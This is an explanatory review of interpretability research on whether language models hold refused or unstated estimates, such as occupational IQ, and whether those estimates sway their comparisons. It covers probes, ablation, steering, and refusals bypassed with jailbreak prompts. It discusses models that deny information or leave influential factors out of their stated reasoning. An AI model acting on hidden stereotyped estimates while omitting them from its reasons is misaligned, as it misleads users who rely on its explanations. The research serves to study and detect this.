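# Whether information a language model does not state still influences its judgements

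## Unstated information and how its influence is measured

A language model can hold information that it does not state, and that information may still affect what it chooses, ranks, recommends or writes. For example, a chat assistant will often decline to give the average IQ of people in an occupation. Suppose a roofer who plans to go back to school asks the assistant what to study, without mentioning intelligence. If the model internally associates roofers with a low average IQ, that association could tilt its advice toward easier courses, and the roofer would have no way of noticing. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) describes a similar case as a possibility, but its experiments test comparisons rather than advice, asking a model to pick which of two occupations has the higher average IQ.

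A claim of hidden influence holds only if the information is present inside the model, the model's visible answer and written reasoning leave it out, and the model's behaviour varies with it. The last condition, which is harder to establish, is that changing the information, and as little else as possible, changes the behaviour.

### What goes on inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it computes a long list of numbers, and each of the model's several dozen layers updates that list by adding to its values. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The answer comes from the hidden state at the last position after the final layer, as Laubrock (2026)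 explains for readers from psychology in *Represented but misread*. Anything that affects the answer therefore has to pass through hidden states, and anyone with a copy of the model can record or alter them while it runs.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. If asked about the IQ of roofers, it may well produce a number, since a number is a likely continuation of such a text.

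Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and continues with stages that reward the answers people or other models prefer. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline certain requests.

Refusal training uses examples and rewards that act on a model's outputs, and a model can learn to change its output without losing the information behind the old one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of four base models to separate safe from unsafe requests, then applied them unchanged to later models that developers had built from those bases. The direction separating the two kinds of request had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the classifiers'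 AUC, the chance that a random unsafe request scores above a random safe one, changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. The study tested the harmfulness of requests, not IQ estimates, but it makes it plausible that a model could still hold an estimate after refusal training has taught it not to state one.

### Four ways information goes unstated

The clearest case of unstated information is a refusal, where a model declines to give information a user asks for, such as the IQ of people in an occupation. Refusals depend on how the question is worded, so a single one is weak evidence, and researchers count them over many questions.

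A model may also deny the information by giving an answer that contradicts what its hidden states or other behaviour indicate. For example, its answer may be that it has no secret instruction, or that it associates nothing in particular with some group of people. Denial is harder to establish than refusal, because an answer can also be false when correct information inside the model fails to reach the output.

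Omission occurs when a model gives reasons for a decision but leaves out something that influenced it. The model may give these reasons in a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. To test for omission, an experimenter can change a suspected factor, such as the name on a job application, and check whether the decision changes even though the stated reasons do not mention that factor. This test does not require examining the model's internal workings.

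Information often goes unstated because nobody has asked for it. For example, a model that answers a multiple-choice question with a single digit may hold information about how likely that answer is to be right, but the format leaves no room to state it. Nearly everything in a hidden state is unstated in this sense, so calling information "unstated" does not imply that the model is concealing it. Unstated information still matters to anyone who wants to know what a judgement is based on.

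### From a hidden state to a number

Shrivastava and Holtzman's procedure for refused estimates is a useful example of how the measurement works. They put each item from several lists, including countries and occupations, into the sentence "This document describes [entity]" and recorded the hidden state at the last token in every layer. The sentence contains no question about IQ, so any information in those hidden states arose without one.

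Next they needed a number for each item. The assistant refuses to give one, so they used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a refusal. A base model, which does not refuse, can also supply numbers. The numbers are the model's outputs and may not be accurate for the occupations. Often no reliable true figure exists, but accuracy does not matter much for measuring influence.

The probe is a simple model that learns to predict the number from the hidden state. Stack the n hidden states, each with d numbers, as the rows of a table A, and write the n target numbers as a list y. Ridge regression then gives one weight per column of the table:

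w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

Here Aᵀ is the table turned on its side, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the researcher has to choose. To get the probe's value for a new item, its readout, multiply each number in that item's hidden state by the matching weight and add up the products. (In practice one also subtracts averages first, or adds a constant.)

The formula gives the weights that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. With λ at zero this is ordinary regression, which fails here. With 4,096 numbers for each of two hundred countries, there are far more weights than examples, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training countries perfectly, and most of those do badly on a new country. The penalty favours small weights. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number, with the values −1, 0 and 1 for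 three items whose targets are −2, 0 and 2. The formula then reduces to w = 4/(2 + λ), so the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 with λ = 2.

Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted a separate probe for each layer and set λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the probe on all training items but one, predicted the one left out, repeated this for every item, and kept the λ with the smallest errors.

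### From choices to scores

The other half of the measurement is behaviour on an indirect task, one that does not ask for the information but whose answer may depend on it. Pairwise comparisons, in which the model has to choose one of two items, are the easiest to score. N items form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 items form 19,900. Shrivastava and Holtzman sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of item. Their task was only mildly indirect, because the question still named the attribute, and the assistants typically refused this task too until a jailbreak got them to choose.

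When choosing between answer options, models often favor the one in a particular position, regardless of its content. To offset this, Laubrock, who asked models whether a human or an AI had written a text, showed every model the two answer options in both orders and averaged the results.

A pile of wins and losses is awkward to compare with a list of readouts. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns it into one score per item. It assumes that each item i has a score sᵢ and that

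P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed wins most probable. If occupation A beats occupation B in three of four comparisons that vary somewhat in wording and order, the best fit sets P(A beats B) to 3/4. The odds are then 3 to 1. The formula makes the odds equal to e raised to the difference between the scores, so that difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding 5 to every score would not change the differences or the probabilities, so researchers fix one score, or the average score, at zero.

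Score differences also add up. If B beats C by the same 3 to 1, A scores about 2.20 above C, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten. This lets a sample of pairs rank items that were never compared directly. But the assumption that differences add up can fail. If a language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single scale describes its choices, and Bradley-Terry scores will hide the cycle by placing the three close together. A smaller problem is that an item that wins every comparison has an infinite best-fitting score. The usual fix is a penalty much like the one in ridge regression.

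### Do the readouts and the choices agree?

Each item now has a readout from its hidden state and a score from the model's choices. Two common measures of agreement between the readouts and scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For each item, take how far its readout is from the average readout and how far its score is from the average score, and multiply the two. Add up these products and divide by the square root of (the sum of squared readout deviations times the sum of squared score deviations). Spearman correlation throws away the distances and compares ranks only. When there are no ties it equals

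ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n the number of items. Bradley-Terry scores and readouts are on different scales, with no reason to expect a straight line between them, so Spearman is the natural choice for comparing them, and it is what Shrivastava and Holtzman used at this step. (To compare readouts with the jailbroken numbers, which share a scale, they used Pearson.)

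Extend the example to a fourth occupation, D, which loses to C by 3 to 1, and suppose that the probe gives these readouts:

| Occupation | Bradley-Terry score | Rank by score | Readout (IQ) | Rank by readout | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.30 | 1 | 118 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2.20 | 2 | 109 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1.10 | 3 | 97 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 101 | 3 | 1 |

The probe ranks the bottom two in the wrong order. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the Spearman correlation is ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The Pearson correlation of the same figures is 0.88. If A's readout were 200 instead of 118, the ranks and the Spearman correlation would stay the same, but the Pearson correlation would drop to 0.81.

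A rank correlation of 0.8 is nearly worthless as evidence when it comes from only four items. Four of the 24 possible orders reach 0.8 or higher, so random guessing would do so one time in six. With 200 items, a correlation that high would almost never occur by chance, but ruling out chance would not establish what the correlation means.

### Why agreement does not show use

A successful probe shows that something in a model's hidden states correlates with a property, but it leaves open whether the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021) sets out this standard objection in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model, and the model's own task plays no part in fitting it. The probe result therefore doesn't establish that the model used its IQ estimate when it compared the occupations.

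A probe's IQ readout can agree with the model's comparisons even if the model doesn't use an IQ estimate to make them, because both may depend on something else. For example, the hidden state for an occupation might encode the usual number of years of schooling. People who write about jobs and IQ tend to give higher figures to jobs that need more schooling, and a model trained on their writing will do the same. The probe could then predict IQ from schooling, and the model could use schooling to make the comparison, so the two would match even if the model contains no IQ estimate until someone asks for one. The design described above is rather exposed to this problem because the probe's targets and the comparisons are both outputs of the same model. Belinkov also reports an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy that shows information can be present without being used. They trained models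 on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden states.

Another worry is that the probe learns the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the input. They tested probes on the language model ELMo, using the task of labelling each word with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real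 categories and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The higher selectivity of linear probes is the main reason researchers prefer them for this kind of work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the same subtraction as the baseline for a probe's accuracy.

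Selectivity can change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than those on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer's probes were more accurate only because that layer made each word's identity easier to pick up.

Control tasks of this type suit properties of single words, and Belinkov found it less clear how to apply them to anything larger. Where each occupation occurs only once in the data, memorising one does not help a probe with the next, so testing on items it did not see in training mostly serves the same purpose. These held-out items have to differ in substance from the training items, because a probe trained on "paediatric nurse" can succeed on "nurse" by resemblance. Laubrock kept each human text and all the AI texts derived from it on the same side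 of the split, and Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt along with any that resembled them. Shuffling the target numbers among the items is an easy extra check. The correlation on held-out items should then fall to about zero, and if it does not, information has leaked from training to test.

The wording of an occupation's name also carries information, and a classifier that only counts words or letter sequences could learn that titles containing "professor" get high numbers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text-only classifier and always guessing the most common answer. The margin can be small. In Tsatsos's study, the probes for unsafe requests beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on a prompt set whose safe half deliberately used alarming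 words. On prompts from other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

If the probe does no better than the text-only classifier, its result is no reason to think that the model computed anything beyond the words, though the model may still have the information and use it. An even tougher test compares the probe with the model's own output, because the difference between the log probabilities of two possible answers may already contain whatever the probe found.

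Finally, researchers often train a probe on each of a model's dozens of layers and report the best one, which inflates the result. Shrivastava and Holtzman, for example, took the highest Spearman correlation across all layers for each attribute. In the four-item example, twenty unrelated layers of pure noise would yield at least one correlation of 0.8 or more about 97% of the time. The inflation is smaller in real experiments, because they have more items and real layers resemble one another. Two recent papers report its size. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the best layer beat a fairly chosen one by 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings instead of text, reports an average inflation of 0.034 and a worst case of 0.191. Researchers can easily avoid this bias by choosing the layer on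 the training items, as Tsatsos did, or by naming it before the experiment. The bias probably matters little for correlations well above 0.5, but it can make a weak result look moderate.

### Taking a direction out

None of these checks settles whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the hidden states and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, and there are two obvious ways to use it.

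Ablation removes it. With v as the direction, scaled to length one, the hidden state h becomes

h′ = h − (h·v)v

so that every item has the same value, zero, along v. If the model's choices then lose their pattern, they apparently needed the direction. If nothing happens, they apparently did not. Both inferences are shakier than they look.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that information can remain along other directions after a probe's direction is removed from a model's hidden states. Jiang used small sequence models on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even. A fresh probe trained on the altered states did as well as the original, scoring 1.000 before and after removal in one case, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another. Suppose that a model stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Ablation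 leaves (0, y). A model that also uses the first copy now fails, while one that uses the second is unaffected, but both still contain y. The experiment therefore tests whether the model depends on the copy that was removed.

Jiang's remedy, which builds on earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, is to keep removing directions and refitting probes until no linear probe does better than chance or a fixed budget runs out, and only then to examine the model's behaviour. Deleting many directions harms a model whatever they contain, so the effect has to be compared with that of removing an equal number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and one other, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated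 at most 4%. In two small pretrained language models, the same procedure on the odd-or-even task eliminated 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random directions, although the erasure mostly remained incomplete in these models. In one run, Jiang removed 23 directions and a fresh probe fell to chance, but the model still solved the task. Either it did not need the information at that layer, or it held the information in a form that no linear probe can detect.

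Even when a probe's direction affects a model's answers, most of the features that make up that direction may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for the truth of statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split its direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's own "True" or "False" answer was to them. The two lists had about 12% in common. Ablating the features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while ablating the same number from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and random features 1%. The gap narrowed but remained when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other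 half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, those from the probe's list alone 8.5%, and random features still 1%.

Ablation may also have no measurable effect even when the property influences the model's judgement. Later layers may rebuild the information that was removed, or the direction may mostly represent something that correlates with the property in the training examples, such as their length or formality, so that removing it leaves the property's own representation intact.

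### Pushing along a direction

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states where ablation takes one away:

h′ = h + αv

with α setting the strength. If pushing the hidden state for "roofer" toward higher IQ readouts made the model pick roofers more often in comparisons, or recommend harder courses to them, then the direction would be enough to move the judgement. Being enough is weaker than being needed. A large push along a direction that the model ordinarily ignores can still carry the hidden state into a region where the output changes. Strong steering effects with no effect of ablation are thus perfectly possible, and a direction that detects a property and steers behaviour has passed two tests out of three. The missing one is whether the behaviour becomes rarer, by more than chance variation, once the direction is gone at every token.

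In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used correlation and then steering to test whether models' confidence in an answer, which they had no occasion to state, affects their behaviour. They put 1,000 four-option questions to several models and recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer. In GPT-4o, low confidence in the first round predicted declining in the second. They also included how hard the question was, how easily outside sources would answer it, and what its text was about as predictors, since these could affect both confidence and declining. Confidence remained about ten times as strong a predictor as any of these.

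Steering required access to hidden states, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's hidden states over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. They then added the resulting direction, or its reverse, to the hidden states while the model answered 500 other questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence.

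That is a large effect, and it shows that this direction is enough to control the choice. However, Kumaran and colleagues built the direction by sorting questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so it partly separates hidden states that lean toward declining from those that do not. Some of the effect could therefore come from changing the decision directly. They attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to the real answers and 26% to a change in how a given confidence turned into a choice. The 67% figure does not rule out a direct effect on the decision, because it includes changes in the probability of declining.

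### Detecting and steering favour different directions

Researchers often steer with the same direction that their probe found. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this is a good idea and found that it mostly is not (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*).

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose that true and false statements differ by one unit on each of two numbers in the hidden state, and that within each group the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. A good detector gives the second number much less weight because it is noisier, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 1/9). But the actual difference between the groups is (1, 1), and if the model's later layers respond to the second number, pushing the hidden state along the detector's direction barely changes that number.

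Sadeghi and Becker built a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, and Σ describes how hidden states vary within a group. A small λ gives a direction that fully accounts for this variation, and a very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. A ridge probe with a constant term, fitted to a yes-or-no property, has a direction in this family.

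They ran the comparison on three assistants, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, with two properties, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. For each of 13 values of λ, and for Δμ itself, they measured how well the direction detected the property on held-out texts and how far it moved the model's behaviour. Because a direction could score higher on steering merely by disturbing the model more, they also measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compared all directions at the same amount of disturbance. They chose the layer beforehand, a little under halfway through each model.

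In all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for steering differed from the best direction for detection and was closer to the plain difference between averages (Δμ). The best detector had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations when the test was repeated across ten layers, and in all six when detection and steering used matching texts. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as Δμ did at equal disturbance. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than Δμ, though that gain shrank or vanished with matching texts.

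The comparison covered only three models and two properties, and no one has repeated it for numerical estimates such as the IQ of an occupation. Still, the result changes how a failed steering experiment should be interpreted. If pushing along a probe's direction doesn't change a model's rankings, the model may not be using the information, or the direction may work well for detecting the information but poorly for changing it. Also steering along the difference between averages, at the same level of disturbance, is a simple way to tell these explanations apart.

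## Refused estimates about countries and occupations

In their July 2025 study, Shrivastava and Holtzman tested three open chat models, all small even for that year. Google's gemma-2-9b-it and gemma-2-2b-it have about 9 billion and 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Yi-6B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, has 6 billion.

The questions covered 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations from a US Department of Labor database, 2,282 political leaders from 177 countries, and 1,000 invented names. Each question was a sentence missing its final number, such as "The average IQ of [occupation] is:". There were 49 questions in all, with between 11 and 14 for each type of item. Some have published answers, such as a country's population. Others make little sense, such as how attractive a country is on a scale from 0 to 100, and questions about invented people have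 no correct answer.

### What the models refused

The average refusal rate was 63%. It was 88% for gemma-2-2b-it, 53% for gemma-2-9b-it and 48% for Yi-6B-Chat, but these averages hide very large differences between questions:

| Question | gemma-2-9b-it | gemma-2-2b-it | Yi-6B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country: average IQ | 79% | 96% | 58% |
| Country: population | 0% | 83% | 1% |
| Occupation: average IQ | 80% | 84% | 22% |
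| Occupation: percentage of women | 10% | 100% | 7% |
| Occupation: yearly income | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Occupation: percentage with a criminal record | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Invented person: height | 0% | 100% | 89% |

The smaller Gemma model declined to give the population of most countries and the income of every occupation. Any almanac lists country populations, so potential harm is an unlikely reason for those refusals. Shrivastava and Holtzman chose questions that a model might refuse either because the answer could be harmful or because the model could be uncertain, and the refusal rates do not show which reason applied. If the model declined because it lacked an estimate, there was no unstated estimate to influence its other judgements.

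The larger Gemma model gave the percentage of women for nine in ten occupations when simply asked, so this attribute is barely a case of refused information for that model. It still produced one of the study's two best results.

### An earlier probe for refused preferences

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, had already looked for judgements behind refusals, and they did so without getting the models to answer. They asked models which of two words was more positive, starting with harmless pairs such as "sad" and "happy", and recorded the hidden state for each word. Then they fitted a list of weights θ so that

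log-odds(a beats b) = θ·(hₐ − h_b)

where hₐ and h_b are the two hidden states. This is the Bradley-Terry model with one change. Each item's score is no longer a free number that one fits to its wins and losses, but comes straight from its hidden state as θ·h. A probe of this kind can therefore score an item that has never taken part in a comparison.

They trained such probes on emotions, on moral and immoral actions, and on pairs of numbers, and applied them to countries, religions, political positions and job titles with "male" or "female" in front. The prompt told the models not to be prejudiced, and models such as Mistral 7B declined to compare countries. The probe's scores for Mistral nonetheless put European countries ahead in 65.6% of their pairings with African ones, and Western countries ahead of Eastern ones in 59.7%. Of the thirteen models, eleven leaned toward Western countries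 and ten toward European ones, going by the published win rates. (The accompanying text gives the second result the wrong way round.)

That set of models includes two versions of the chat model WizardVicuna, an ordinary one and an "uncensored" one without safety alignment. The ordinary version ranked Western countries above Eastern ones 62.2% of the time and the uncensored version 61.3%, so safety alignment apparently had little effect on this association. GPT-J, an older model, favoured left-wing over right-wing positions in 71.3% of pairs, while a copy with further training on a far-right message board did so in only 44.7%. Later training can therefore change such associations, at least when it consists of text about the subject.

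Tang and colleagues interpret these scores as implicit preferences. A more modest interpretation is that "Ethiopia" scored closer to the unpleasant end than "Italy" on a probe for pleasant and unpleasant words, perhaps because of the news stories in which the names appear. The models that declined to compare countries gave no answers to check the scores against, so the study showed that the associations existed but not whether they influenced the models' judgements.

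### Predicting the refused numbers

Shrivastava and Holtzman used two prompts that bypass refusal to get the model's own number for each item, which served as the target answer. One prompt always worked, and the other worked for 81% of the refused questions on average. They dropped the items for which the second prompt failed. For gemma-2-2b-it and country IQ, this meant dropping every country the model had initially refused.

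The probes then predicted these numbers from the models' hidden states while reading a neutral sentence containing the item's name. For gemma-2-9b-it, the Pearson correlation on held-out items was around 0.7 for most combinations of item type and attribute, and above 0.9 for some. The two smaller models did markedly worse, although many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Countries gave the best results, with correlations above 0.8 for average IQ across the models.

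If a probe's predictions have a correlation of r with the model's estimates, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of those estimates. For example, if the IQs a model gives for occupations have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best linear prediction misses by about 7 points at r = 0.7, 6 at 0.8 and a little over 4 at 0.9. A probe of this quality separates the top of the list from the bottom but is unreliable at ordering occupations that are close together.

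The probes did poorly on political leaders and invented names, which makes their successes somewhat more believable. If they had succeeded on countries only because they were flexible, they should have done at least as well on the names, since they had 1,000 names to learn from and only 222 countries. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the models may have no linear representation of these attributes, or that the answers vary too much from prompt to prompt for any probe to match them.

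They report no comparison with a classifier that sees only the item's name. This comparison would be most useful for occupations, because the Labor Department's list contains families of nearly identical titles, including dozens of kinds of postsecondary teacher. If members of one family are in both the training and the test set, shared words alone could produce a decent correlation. But country names share few words, and the results were strongest for countries, so wording is unlikely to explain all of the results.

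Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on hidden states from the bypass prompts, which do ask for the number. With the prompt that always worked, this raised the correlations by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. With the less reliable prompt, the change ranged from a drop of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. Their two interpretations of these results are hard to reconcile. When they present the results, they say the models may be making up answers to suit the prompt instead of drawing on an existing estimate. In their discussion, they call the improvement slight and conclude that the prompts "really are excavating latent 'beliefs' from models".

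A rise from 0.7 to 0.8 is fairly large, since it increases the share of variance the probe explains from 49% to 64%. But it does not show that the models made the numbers up. A model that is about to produce a number has already done most of the computation, so its hidden states should predict that number better than hidden states from a sentence with no request. A simpler check would have been to compare the numbers the same model gave in response to the two prompts. If the model has one estimate of each country's average IQ, both prompts should produce roughly the same ranking. The study does not report this comparison.

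### From base model to chat model

If the chat models do hold estimates that they decline to give, the obvious source is pretraining. To test this, Shrivastava and Holtzman gave the unfinished sentences directly to the base versions of the same three models, recorded the numbers, and trained probes to predict them from each base model's hidden states. They then applied those probes, without retraining, to the corresponding chat model's hidden states and compared the predictions with the numbers that the chat model gave when a prompt bypassed its refusals.

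They assumed that base models do not refuse, which is nearly true for sentences of this kind, but base models do refuse some harmful requests. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), 21% of the base Llama-3.1-8B model's replies to harmful requests opened with a refusal phrase, compared with 98% for the chat version.

A transfer like this can succeed only if, after post-training, the chat model still keeps the estimate in roughly the same place in its hidden states and its estimates still rank the items in roughly the same way. The numbers may change. Correlation ignores a constant shift, so if a chat model put every country exactly 15 points above its base model, a probe that was perfect on the base model would still score a correlation of 1.

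For many attributes, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model, most clearly for countries. Among the occupation questions, IQ and percentage of women transferred best. Transfer was often poor for political leaders and invented names, and was less reliable when the comparison numbers came from the less dependable bypass prompt. In many of these failures, the chat model's own probe had also done badly, so there was little to transfer. Where the chat model's own probe worked and the base model's did not, either the estimates or their location must have changed. The paper does not correlate the base model's numbers with the chat model's, which would have helped to show which changed.

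Other work makes the successful transfers less surprising. Du and colleagues trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones, then applied them to the chat version. Across six sets of statements, their accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of probes trained on the chat version. Du and colleagues also tested causation by adding the base model's truth direction to the chat model's hidden states. This flipped the chat model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as well as adding its own direction did, with a difference of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip.

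When Du and colleagues removed the chat model's own refusal direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%. Removing the refusal direction they had found in the base model left refusals at 95%. Post-training had therefore created most of the refusal mechanism along a new direction, while barely changing the representation of truth. Shrivastava and Holtzman propose something similar for IQ estimates, that refusal is added to the model without changing the underlying information.

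Shrivastava and Holtzman write in their abstract that instruction tuning does not "even relocate" harmful information, but a probe can still work after the information has moved a fair amount. A probe measures only the part of a hidden state that lies along its own direction. If the direction that separates two groups turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation, at least when the groups form round clouds. For a turn of 30 degrees, that is 87%. Tsatsos, who measured turns of this size for the harmfulness of requests, also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Those directions turned by similar amounts in reasoning models that a developer had trained on a stronger model's output. A probe can therefore transfer successfully even if there has been a general shift in the hidden states, as long as the shift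 is moderate.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Shrivastava and Holtzman connect the transfer results to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Under this hypothesis, an assistant that has learned to politely refuse questions about IQ would still retain the number it would otherwise have given.

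The results fit this hypothesis well for country IQ and several other attributes. They do not test the whole hypothesis, since an estimate of IQ is a small piece of knowledge and hardly a capability. The hypothesis makes no clear prediction for the attributes that failed to transfer. For example, if a base model has no stable estimate of how many hours a prime minister sleeps, a chat model cannot preserve one.

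A common complaint about the hypothesis is that it is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack precise definitions, which allows critics to attack versions its supporters may not hold. Some critics, for example, take it to imply that performance should level off after very little post-training, and then show that on many tasks it does not. The paper's alternative is based on the length of the program needed to get a given performance out of a model. In tests with SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, post-training greatly shortened the programs needed for the same strong performance.

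Refusal training, by contrast, makes a small class of answers harder to elicit. Base models gave an IQ estimate when prompted with an unfinished sentence, while chat models often needed a much longer prompt. The probe results make it plausible that the answer was largely the same. The hypothesis is therefore easier to defend as a claim about how hard information is to elicit. This does not show that post-training affects only the last step before the answer. Laubrock found that post-training largely preserved how models represented a text but changed how their answers used that representation, sometimes through weights in early layers.

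The preserved information does not necessarily influence the chat model. A model could keep its old estimates through post-training without using them.

### Fifteen thousand comparisons

Shrivastava and Holtzman looked for influence by having the chat models compare items two at a time. They asked which of two items had more (or less) of a named attribute, then listed the items. For each attribute, they drew 15,000 random pairs and converted the models' choices into Bradley-Terry scores. They excluded invented names because neither bypass prompt got the models to compare them.

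Since they always drew the same number of pairs, coverage depends heavily on the length of the list:

| | Countries | Occupations | Political leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 222 | 939 | 2,282 |
| Possible pairs | 24,531 | 440,391 | 2,602,621 |
| Share of pairs sampled | 61% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Comparisons per item | 135 | 32 | 13 |
| Standard error of a score, at best | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The comparisons per item count each pair twice, once for each member, which gives 2 × 15,000 / 939, or about 32, for occupations. The last row follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. A comparison that an item wins with probability p gives p(1 − p) units of information about its score, which is highest, at 1/4, when the two items are evenly matched. Thirty-two comparisons therefore give at most 8 units. The standard error is one over the square root of the information, so it is at least about 0.35.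 An error of this size would turn even odds into about 1.4 to 1.

Sampling only 3.4% of pairs does little damage. Scores are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other, and random pairs will almost certainly connect a list of 939 items once each item has more than about seven comparisons. The remaining noise mostly weakens correlations. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, errors of 0.35 would make a true correlation of 0.74 appear as 0.70. For political leaders, the correlation would shrink more, by about 12%.

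For gemma-2-9b-it, the Spearman correlation between readouts and comparison scores exceeded 0.7 for occupation IQ and for percentage of women. Correlations for countries were higher still on average. Attributes with good probes also tended to have good transfer from the base model and good agreement with the comparisons. Shrivastava and Holtzman take this as a sign that the model may be using a standard direction for occupation IQ whenever the subject comes up. It might also mean only that the model answers some questions more consistently than others, because an attribute with erratic answers would score badly in all of these tests regardless of the internal mechanism.

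Picking the best layer for each attribute can't account for correlations above 0.7. If gemma-2-9b-it's 42 layers contained only noise, the best of them would reach a correlation of about 0.07 across 939 occupations and about 0.15 across 222 countries.

### Whether the model uses the estimates

Shrivastava and Holtzman make a stronger claim in their abstract than later in the paper, and the evidence supports the later wording better. In the abstract, they write that the information is not merely left over in chat models but "is actively used by them". In the discussion, they claim "some preliminary confidence" that the representations play a part in the model's decisions. In the conclusion, they take their results as a hint that models "may be 'using' these representations".

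Part of the difficulty is that the comparison closely resembles the original question. A model that gives roofers an IQ of 98 and lawyers one of 115 will presumably pick lawyers when asked which group has the higher IQ. Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes learned to predict the numbers, so their readouts will agree with the comparisons to some extent merely because the model is consistent. Suppose the readouts correlate at 0.8 with the model's numbers, and those numbers correlate at 0.9 with its comparison scores. If the readouts and comparison scores have nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The published figures for occupations are above 0.7.

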